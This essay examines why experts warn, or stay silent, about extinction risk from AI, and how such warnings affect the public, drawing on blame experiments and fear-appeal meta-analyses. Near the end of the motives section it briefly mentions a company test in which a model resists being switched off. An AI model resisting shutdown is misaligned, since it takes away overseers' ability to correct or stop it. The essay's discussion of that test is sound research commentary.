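The researchers told half the participants that the public would know who had warned them, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 among identified participants and 5.25 among anonymous ones. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 among identified participants and 2.90 among anonymous ones. Identified participants were less willing to warn, but their average was still above the scale's midpoint of 4.

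People worried more about blame when the disaster was unlikely. Another 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but concern about blame averaged 4.39 for the unlikely storm and 3.65 for the likely one. Participants who imagined the unlikely storm were also more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined. In a similar study about a possible loss of public revenue, 498 elected local politicians in the United States also preferred anonymity more when the loss was large and unlikely.

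The team then asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about two AI risks, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but smaller. It asked them to treat both as equally important to prepare for. On average, they worried more about criticism when warning of the unlikely, severe risk (3.56) than the likely, smaller one (2.96).

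In all these comparisons, the unlikely harm was also the bigger one. The results therefore don't show whether people fear being wrong or sounding outlandish, and someone who warns of human extinction has reason to fear both.

The fear of blame is realistic. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Caviola and colleagues found that people consider a warning less justified if the danger never arrives. Even judges and lawyers showed this bias, although their work requires them to judge decisions fairly.

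Participants were much more willing to mention an unlikely danger when somebody else had already done so, because they would not take the blame alone. They were also more willing when they had objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see in the sky. When a danger did not materialise, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said beforehand how unlikely it was. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research in which people were also more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability. Experts who put a number on the risk from AI therefore protect themselves as well as informing their listeners.

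### Imagined warnings and real ones

Nobody in these studies lost a job or a friend, so the results show what people expect to feel, not what they would do. The virus study also assured all participants that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, but in practice an anonymous message is easy to ignore. Participants were told to believe the 5 percent figure, whereas a real expert has to decide whether to trust it. The average response is also a poor guide to unusual people. Most researchers could dread publicity while a few enjoy it, in which case the public would hear mainly from those few.

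Working forecasters do describe similar pressures, though. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), one said that failed forecasts lead people to dismiss reliable ones as well. Another pointed out that a correct forecast can also hurt the forecaster, because people may accuse them of causing what they predicted. The same forecaster recalled a book by Alan Greenspan, a former head of the American central bank, that was still in the shops when the 2008 financial crisis began. As the forecaster remembered it, Greenspan had expected no recession for 50 years. False reassurance can damage a reputation too, but experts who say nothing in public avoid that risk.

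Scientists who warn of a danger may also lose standing with their colleagues. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Price (2022) argues that new technological dangers are rare and hard to study, so identifying one requires speculation. Colleagues may then disapprove of these scientists both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Price compares their situation to that of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, which most physicists reject. He thinks the culture of science is badly suited to handling warnings of catastrophe, because wrongly dismissing one could do so much harm.

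### Doom as advertising

Critics who say that people benefit from warning about AI usually mean AI companies. Serazio thinks that even a sincere warning works as advertising, because customers may conclude that a machine able to wipe out civilisation can also handle routine work such as answering emails.

The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives examples of how AI companies can gain attention and trust by warning about their own products. In 2019 OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway, and the main result was more curiosity about OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its Mythos model because the model could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The column adds that sellers have long known how to gain trust by admitting a weakness, and that this works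 especially well on educated or sceptical audiences.

These examples are all warnings about a particular product. A buyer who hears "Our model can break into operating systems" learns what the model can do, and the column itself calls Anthropic's evidence unsettling, so the warning may have been both true and good for business. "AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade" is a much worse advertisement, because it describes a future system that any company might build and gives nobody a reason to prefer Anthropic's chatbot to Google's.

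Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction sold subscriptions, we would expect companies to use it more in their advertisements. Investors are a different audience, and The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* says that the industry's warnings excite them and that huge fundraising rounds often follow. But AI executives constantly talk about danger and their companies constantly raise money, so nearly every round will follow some warning. To show that the warnings helped, someone would have to compare what investors did after warnings with what they did when executives kept quiet.

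### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Critics on the American right more often suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to protect itself. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for regulation of the leading American AI companies and for outside evaluators based permanently inside them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such rules would burden new companies most and help Anthropic. The economic argument is plausible. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend 50%. The burden could be even heavier for developers who give their models away.

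The article also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. According to the article, Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further and claims that Anthropic and its associates control all the institutions that would do the regulating. A grant from a foundation whose co-founder later joined the company does not amount to control, but a legislator should still ask who pays the evaluators.

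An experiment supports the general suspicion that people at the top exaggerate threats. Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, had people play a cooperative game in which they could pay to make a threat to the group look worse than it was. Players in privileged positions spent more on this, particularly when others could compete for their place. The exaggeration made the group cooperate more and let the privileged players keep their privileges. Outside the experiment, such threats include natural disasters and hostile groups, which nobody blames on the leader. An AI executive who exaggerates the danger of AI risks more than the players did, because he draws attention to a threat that his own company is helping to create.

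The charge also does more to explain why a company would want regulation than why it would talk about extinction. When Amodei asked the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023, he cited misuse in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Those dangers can justify the same rules without any mention of extinction. One of the five principles for legislation that he published in late November 2026 is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would restrict the leading companies far more than a start-up. Others, such as compulsory testing, could hurt small firms unless the law exempted them. People can check a bill for such exemptions, and for who chooses the auditors, without knowing what Amodei wants.

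### Distraction and careers

After the 2023 extinction statement, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. He knew many of the signatories and thought most were sincere, but he wondered why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He argued that worrying about a hypothetical catastrophe would cost the industry less than fixing AI's existing bias, surveillance and energy use. He predicted that companies would respond to the extinction risk with vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science departments. Fixing the existing problems would take staff and money, and companies had recently been laying off their ethics teams.

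Calo's argument fit 2023 better than it fits 2026, because the statement he was discussing required nothing specific of companies. Amodei's November principles would let the government block the training of a model, which would cost a company far more than a workshop. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, still calls talk of doomsday a misdirection, but he blames the press. He thinks it is ignoring the collapse of the regulators that are supposed to protect the public. If he is right, newspapers have chosen their subject badly, but that isn't evidence that the people they quote are trying to hide anything.

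Individuals can gain from warnings even when their employers lose. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups among the rewards for speaking out against AI companies, though he adds that these rewards don't invalidate the warnings. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng mentions people who back safety laws and might then sell companies help complying with them. He also describes how someone can make a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, say something stronger next time, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with it.

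The process Ng describes doesn't require anyone to plan or lie, so the people it affects can be completely sincere. That makes it more believable than a conspiracy, but also very hard to test. It would equally affect people who say that AI is safe, since they have admirers too. Ng admits that anyone's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

### Three replies and a question about slowdowns

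Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all the stories about company motives. He begins with experts who have no stake in the companies, citing the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents are mostly academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio never belonged to a major AI company. This is a strong reply to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they never exploit it. Alexander also can't know that people inside the companies are "no more likely" to raise the alarm than people outside, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of their staff.

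Alexander then points out that several executives were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and told a podcast that he hoped rival developers would cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money. Alexander describes Amodei in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia about releasing OpenAI's work, which suggests that its fears about GPT-2 may have been excessive caution more than a publicity stunt.

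Amodei cannot have been promoting a 2026 share sale in 2013, so this is good evidence that he believes what he says. It is weaker evidence of why he chooses a particular moment, wording or law. Sam Altman's record is less consistent. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status", from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that he left this out when he addressed Congress in 2023 and listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns. Yet The Straits Times quotes him saying "We face existential risk" that year. If he were using the threat of extinction to win favourable laws, he would very likely have mentioned it to Congress.

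Alexander's last reply is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Kantrowitz's point that warnings invite pauses and hearings supports this reply, because AI was already unpopular in the United States and the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations.

GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* disputes this, because the laboratories are short of money and data centres and might welcome a slower pace. A company that has to slow down anyway loses less if its rivals must slow down too. This reasonably explains why an executive might support a coordinated slowdown, but not why a company would slow down alone. HotAir quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Its rivals had no obligation to wait. If Anthropic was short of computers, it could conceivably have lost little by waiting,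 so it would help to know whether it had the machines ready.

Anthropic's valuation also doesn't show whether warning the public helped or hurt the company. The New Republic cited a projected valuation of $2 trillion in September, and HotAir reports that the company went public at about $1.5 trillion. The warnings evidently did not ruin the sale, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

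The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current employees of AI companies rarely give interviews about extinction because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He says the most worried tend to resign so that they can talk. Evan Hubinger's post shows that the pressure does not silence everyone. Still, making the best witnesses ask for permission fits poorly with the theory that companies want frightening publicity, because such companies would encourage their staff to provide it.

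### Which motives fit whom

The four charges suit some people much better than others.

| Who warns | What they might gain | What they might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads | An impressive product, favourable rules | Growth, public goodwill |
| Employees | Fame, a new career | Their job, shares, future employers |
| Academics | Attention, research money | Their colleagues' respect |
| Campaigners | Donations, influence | Credibility if nothing happens |

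Company heads have the most to gain from advertising and regulation. The evidence suggests that Amodei sincerely fears AI and prefers remedies his company can accept. Listeners can therefore trust his warnings more than his choice of laws. The desire to advertise explains his company's announcements about Mythos better than it explains his fear of extinction.

Employees usually own shares, but a personal warning is a poor way to raise their value. Someone with $5 million in shares would gain $5,000 if her post raised the company's value by a tenth of a percent, and she could lose her job for posting it. Raising the share price is an even less plausible motive for people who give up shares to speak, as Jacob Coxon did. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Both men may have been motivated by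 the prospect of a new career, but few people could count on one before resigning.

Academics have no product to advertise and no rivals to shut out. The donations to computer science departments that Calo mentions might tempt some of them to warn, and so might attention. But those who warn also risk the disapproval that Price describes and the criticism that the 500 AI researchers said they worried about. A famous scientist near the end of a career, such as Hinton, has less to lose than a young one, which may be why the public hears more from famous scientists.

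Campaigners want to stop the AI companies, so it makes little sense to accuse them of advertising for those companies. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Elon Musk not to found OpenAI, and advised Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. But campaigners' income, friends and reputation may depend on the danger being real. Ng's account of people who grow more extreme and then feel bound by what they have said fits campaigners best, since they would have to give up their life's work if they changed their minds.

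### What a motive tells the listener

A speaker's motives matter when listeners can't check a claim and have to take the speaker's word for it, though they don't make the claim true or false.

How much a speaker's incentives matter depends on whether he would have given the same warning without believing it. Suppose that 80 percent of executives who think AI is dangerous would say so in public, and that 10 percent of those who think it is safe would also call it dangerous. When an executive gives a warning, the odds that he believes it rise eightfold. If warnings attract so much investment that 60 percent of those who think AI is safe would give one too, the odds rise by only a third. If every executive would give one, listeners learn nothing from it. Critics who treat the profit motive as a refutation overlook that a warning is evidence that AI is safe only if executives who think it is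 safe are more likely to warn than those who think it is dangerous.

The calculation is about what the executive believes, and he may be wrong. Coxon's shares show that he meant what he said, but Bode points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which affects how much he could have learned there. The strength of an argument or an experiment depends much less on who presents it. If a company publishes a test in which its model resists being switched off, other researchers can repeat the test, whatever the company hoped to gain by publishing it.

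People who offer reassurance deserve the same scrutiny. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how decision-makers should treat new dangers, says that people have a reason to attack whoever issues a warning that threatens their interests. It advises listening to experts even when their message is unwelcome, and designing institutions so that, for example, hospital managers cannot overrule consultants on critical care.

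### Making honest warnings easier

Caviola and colleagues propose systems that would let experts warn anonymously, publishing their estimates, arguments, evidence and qualifications, and perhaps the kind of organisation they work for. Such systems would be most useful for hearing from current employees of AI companies, whose views outsiders need but seldom hear. A simple version would be an anonymous survey of everyone at the leading companies.

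However, anonymity can make a warning less convincing. Listeners believed Coxon partly because he gave something up, and an anonymous employee can't show them any sacrifice. A person who risks nothing by warning also has less reason to be careful. A trusted body could reduce both problems by checking each expert's credentials in confidence and keeping a private record of their earlier warnings.

Another remedy is to ask experts routinely for every risk they can think of, including unlikely ones, with an estimate for each. Someone who answers a compulsory question can't easily be accused of seeking attention. Amodei's November principles would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. If every company had to publish its assessments, the assessments would also be less useful as advertising. But a company may understate the danger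 of its own product, and a long list of unlikely risks can hide the one that matters, so someone outside the company would have to read the assessments closely.

Joint statements spread the blame, which helps because warning first is much harder than warning later. In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed how one warning can set off others. The people who think the danger most likely, or who care least about their reputations, speak first, and each one makes it easier for the next. This can mislead the public, because the first experts it hears from are the most alarmed. Later signatures are also weaker evidence of conviction, because signing has become safe. Hundreds of people can seldom agree on a probability. The 2023 statement on extinction gave none, so its signatories lacked the protection that a stated likelihood provides.

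None of these measures removes outcome bias in the audience. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that when no catastrophe comes, people should ask what probability the warner gave and whether it was high enough to justify precautions. But Katja Grace writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that an alarmist could then excuse any number of false alarms by saying that each danger was unlikely. She suggests collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them.

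It takes many warnings to judge how well someone estimates risks. If someone gives 20 separate warnings of a 5 percent risk and is right about the odds each time, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 20 dangers arrives, so 20 false alarms are only weak evidence that the person overstated the risk. After 100 such warnings the chance that none arrives is 0.6 percent, which is hard to put down to luck. Nobody can give 100 separate warnings of human extinction, but people who fear it also make predictions about cyberattacks, laboratory accidents and what next year's models will do, and those can be scored.

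## What warnings do to the people who hear them

People who warn about AI hope listeners will do something about the danger, while critics expect listeners to panic, give up or forget the harms AI already causes. Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly about health, and a few recent studies have tested warnings about AI. The older research is much larger, and it suggests that fear usually makes people slightly more willing to do what a message recommends.

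### How fear leads to action

Suppose a poster says that tetanus can kill and that anyone can catch it through a dirty wound. According to the extended parallel process model, a theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, a reader first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If either seems low, she ignores the poster. If both seem high, she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she is able to take it (self-efficacy).

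A reader who believes that the vaccine works and that she can get it will get vaccinated. Witte calls this danger control. A reader who doubts either will try to get rid of the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or resenting the people who raised it. Witte calls this fear control. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of fear appeals about alcohol, describes Witte's model as one of the most widely applied and best researched in its field. If the model is right, someone who warns of extinction without suggesting a remedy may drive people away from the subject.

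The evidence supports a milder version of this. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if fear had no effect.

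Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they were able to take it, as Witte's model predicts. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without this assurance. Very frightening messages were no less effective than moderately frightening ones.

The results are less encouraging for behaviour alone. *Threatening communication*, a 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied the threat and the reassurance independently and measured behaviour. A greater threat changed behaviour only when the reassurance was strong, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Only six experiments met the criteria, so the evidence is weaker on the size of the effect than on the need for reassurance.

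The kind of reassurance people get also matters. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action worked and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no clear difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it). These figures mostly compare different experiments, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

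This suggests that someone warning about AI should explain why a proposed law would reduce the danger. Encouragement may still help too. Telling people they can get an injection adds little because most already know it, but few people think they can influence the development of AI. We can't tell from health experiments whether reassuring them would help.

### Why health messages may be a poor guide

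About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, but those about the environment or society had an effect of only 0.06. If we compared a random person who saw the frightening message with a random person who didn't, the one who saw it would be more persuaded about 65 times in 100 for cancer and 52 times in 100 for the environment or society.

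AI is more like the environment than like vaccination. A vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, but a letter to a senator about AI helps only if enough other people write and the government acts. The effect of 0.06 comes from just 11 comparisons, but it is a better starting guess for AI warnings than the overall average.

Political campaigns also need people to act repeatedly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once. If the same is true of AI warnings, they should be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them involved for years.

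Changing people's minds is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear affected attitudes and the search for information more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

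*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues that may explain this. They doubt that emotions directly cause behaviour, and think they mainly help people learn from what they have done. A driver who frightens himself by overtaking before a bend remembers the feeling and doesn't do it again. People can learn this way from a break-in by AI agents, but they can't learn this way about superintelligence, because nobody has had a narrow escape from one.

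### Whether extinction stories distract people

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors wanted people to discuss the risks AI poses today. Their complaint assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another, and researchers have tested that assumption on individual readers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the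 style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants did not become less convinced that AI could cause present harms, and in the first experiment they became slightly more convinced, by 0.18 points. They considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

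One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. The third experiment was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which chance could easily produce. Together, the three experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on readers, but a small one remains possible.

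*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, goes too far when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

A person can worry more about everything at once, but a legislative committee that holds ten hearings a year has to choose its subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made its documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

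The evidence about institutions is indirect. Grunewald argued in *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023) that both concerns can coexist. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his finding that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on the catastrophic risks of the largest models.

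Newsom evidently did not neglect present harms in favour of speculative ones. The funding figures are less persuasive, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared. Work on present harms might have received even more money if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

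### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument can change people's minds more than a few headlines can. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question before and after the event. This version asked people to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

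The rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 percent overstates how much people changed their minds. They chose from seven ranges, and the study counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same range twice, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

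People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard or read a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have changed more because the arguments are convincing and they had more to learn, or because people who haven't heard the counterarguments are easier to persuade. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, though an hour is a short time to become well informed.

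The study can't show how a typical member of the public would respond. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half of the roughly 180 people there did not complete both surveys. Some may have given higher figures the second time because they felt higher figures were expected at the event. The study had no control group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic instead. Soares is also one of the study's two authors. The study acknowledges most of these limits, and says that nobody knows whether other speakers or audiences would produce the same result.

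### Extinction or jobs

Some people who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe think campaigners should talk to the public about other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) accepts that AI could cause human extinction but argues that saying so will not build public pressure. It recommends talking about jobs and children instead. Its four authors work for a campaign agency and two organisations concerned with AI and technology policy.

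A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages and asking which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

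The survey is good evidence that Americans found its messages about jobs more compelling than its messages about extinction. It doesn't show that the extinction messages failed. Some theme has to come last even if every message makes people more willing to act, and the survey had no comparison group that saw no messages. The wording of three messages can also affect a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real.

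Trippenbach and colleagues also cite data on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked after the 2023 statement on extinction, but at a very low level. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old and his family's lawsuit over an AI chatbot. This suggests that one family's tragedy raised more interest in regulation than a warning from hundreds of experts. But search figures jump with the news, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, and are a poor measure of lasting political support.

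Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to care about things outside their experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects responses to AI warnings.

The first explanation looks doubtful. It comes from terror management theory, which says thoughts of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues used 89 samples in which the message mentioned death to test three of the theory's predictions about when this would help or hinder a message. The evidence supported none of them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also took the extinction headlines seriously enough to revise their beliefs.

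Trippenbach and colleagues raise a counterexample to the third explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though nobody had experienced such a war. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, and it suggests that AI warnings may become more effective if people see serious accidents.

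Soares had already rejected this kind of advice on his book's website. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for being direct:

- People notice when someone argues for a cause that is not his real concern, and they trust him less.
- Direct talk works better than campaigners expect. At one dinner, other guests brought up terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out.
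- Laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
- There may not be enough time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to extinction.

Soares's second reason is an anecdote about an official who had chosen to attend a dinner about AI. He doesn't say how many others were unimpressed. He says that avoiding the subject has backfired "on various occasions" but doesn't describe them, and he admits he has no expertise in politics. His third reason is stronger because it concerns what the laws would do. A ban on chatbots for children would please many of the people who responded to messages about children but would not slow the development of superintelligence.

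Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will produce broad measures, such as compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, that would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They acknowledge that campaigns might instead lead to parental controls. Their evidence is about which subject gets people's attention, and neither they nor Soares shows which subject leads to better laws.

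The two sides are also thinking of different audiences. An official who can spend an hour with Soares may be open to an argument that a person answering an online survey would dismiss. Campaigners could warn the general public about both extinction and job losses, which would meet Soares's demand for honesty. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction would not make people care much less about jobs. But the 2025 survey tested only messages with a single theme, so it can't show how people would respond to a combined warning.

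### From opinions to lasting action

None of the AI studies shows that a warning led people to do anything.

| | Participants | Comparison group | What the study reports | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people online | People who read no headlines | Beliefs about AI's risks and benefits | None reported |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a talk | None | Estimated risk, confidence and priority | None |
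| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people online | None | Which messages people found most and least compelling | None |

Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring action. They gave some participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report in the main text of their paper how many signed. Signing also takes only seconds and might not lead to any further action.

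A better experiment would show each person a warning about jobs, a warning about extinction or no warning, and count how many wrote to their representatives over the next six months. It would have to be large, because few people write to politicians. If 2 percent wrote after the warning about jobs and 1 percent after the one about extinction, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Polls since September 2026 cover longer periods than these studies, but they can't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of other news.

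### Anxiety, fatalism and students

Critics say that warnings make people anxious or convince them that nothing can be done. If so, warnings could weaken the public pressure they are meant to create.

The research on fear appeals gives some reason to doubt that this happens often. Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction, by 0.23 standard deviations, even when they cast doubt on whether the recommended action would work. But the doubts were mild. One message said that people could catch HIV even while using a condom, which is much less discouraging than saying that everyone will die whatever they do. Messages that said the recommended action was difficult had an effect of only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

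The Harvard audience showed no obvious signs of fatalism. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, even as their estimates of the risk went up. But people can agree with that statement and still feel hopeless, and the survey didn't measure hopelessness. The talk also left room for hope, because even if a superintelligence would kill everyone, governments can still prevent people from building one. Listeners would have much more reason to give up if a speaker said that somebody was bound to build it, but none of these studies tested that message.

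There is even less evidence about anxiety. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in one experiment about their feelings towards AI, but the main text of their paper doesn't report the answers. Surveys of general mood can't easily separate fear of extinction from other fears. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in five countries in which 57 percent of students said they felt daunted by the future, and 60 percent were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. Warnings about jobs can frighten people too, so warning about unemployment instead of extinction would not necessarily make the public calmer.

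Another complaint is that warnings discourage students from working in AI. To test this, researchers would have to find students who had changed their plans and rule out other reasons, such as the fear that AI will do most programming itself. Even if researchers found an effect, people would disagree about whether it was harmful. Someone who thinks AI is safe and useful would regret losing a talented engineer, while Soares would presumably be glad that the engineer had decided not to help build a superintelligence.

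Warnings also bring some people into the field. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in the AI safety community to act, though they consider such people unusual. Surveys of the public would probably miss them. If a warning reached 10 million people and persuaded one in 10,000 to work on the problem, it would recruit 1,000 people, but a random survey of 1,063 listeners would have a 90 percent chance of including none of them.

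## Earlier warnings that proved false and dangers that went unheeded

Nobody knows yet whether the warnings about superintelligence will prove right, but we can check older warnings about diseases, chemicals, earthquakes and computers against what happened. Critics of AI warnings can cite the swine flu of 1976, which never spread, while defenders can cite asbestos, which kept killing people long after the first warnings about it. Because either side can pick examples that support its view, a list of cases selected by a rule would be more useful.

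A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. If people fix a dam after an engineer's warning and the dam holds, the warning may well have been right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mostly describes dangers that governments ignored for too long, such as leaded petrol and the mercury that poisoned people around Minamata Bay in Japan. The first volume, from 2001, contained only such cases. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for examples themselves.

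They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four works. They judged which were genuine using the definition in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). It requires that a regulator acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases met this definition.

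| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
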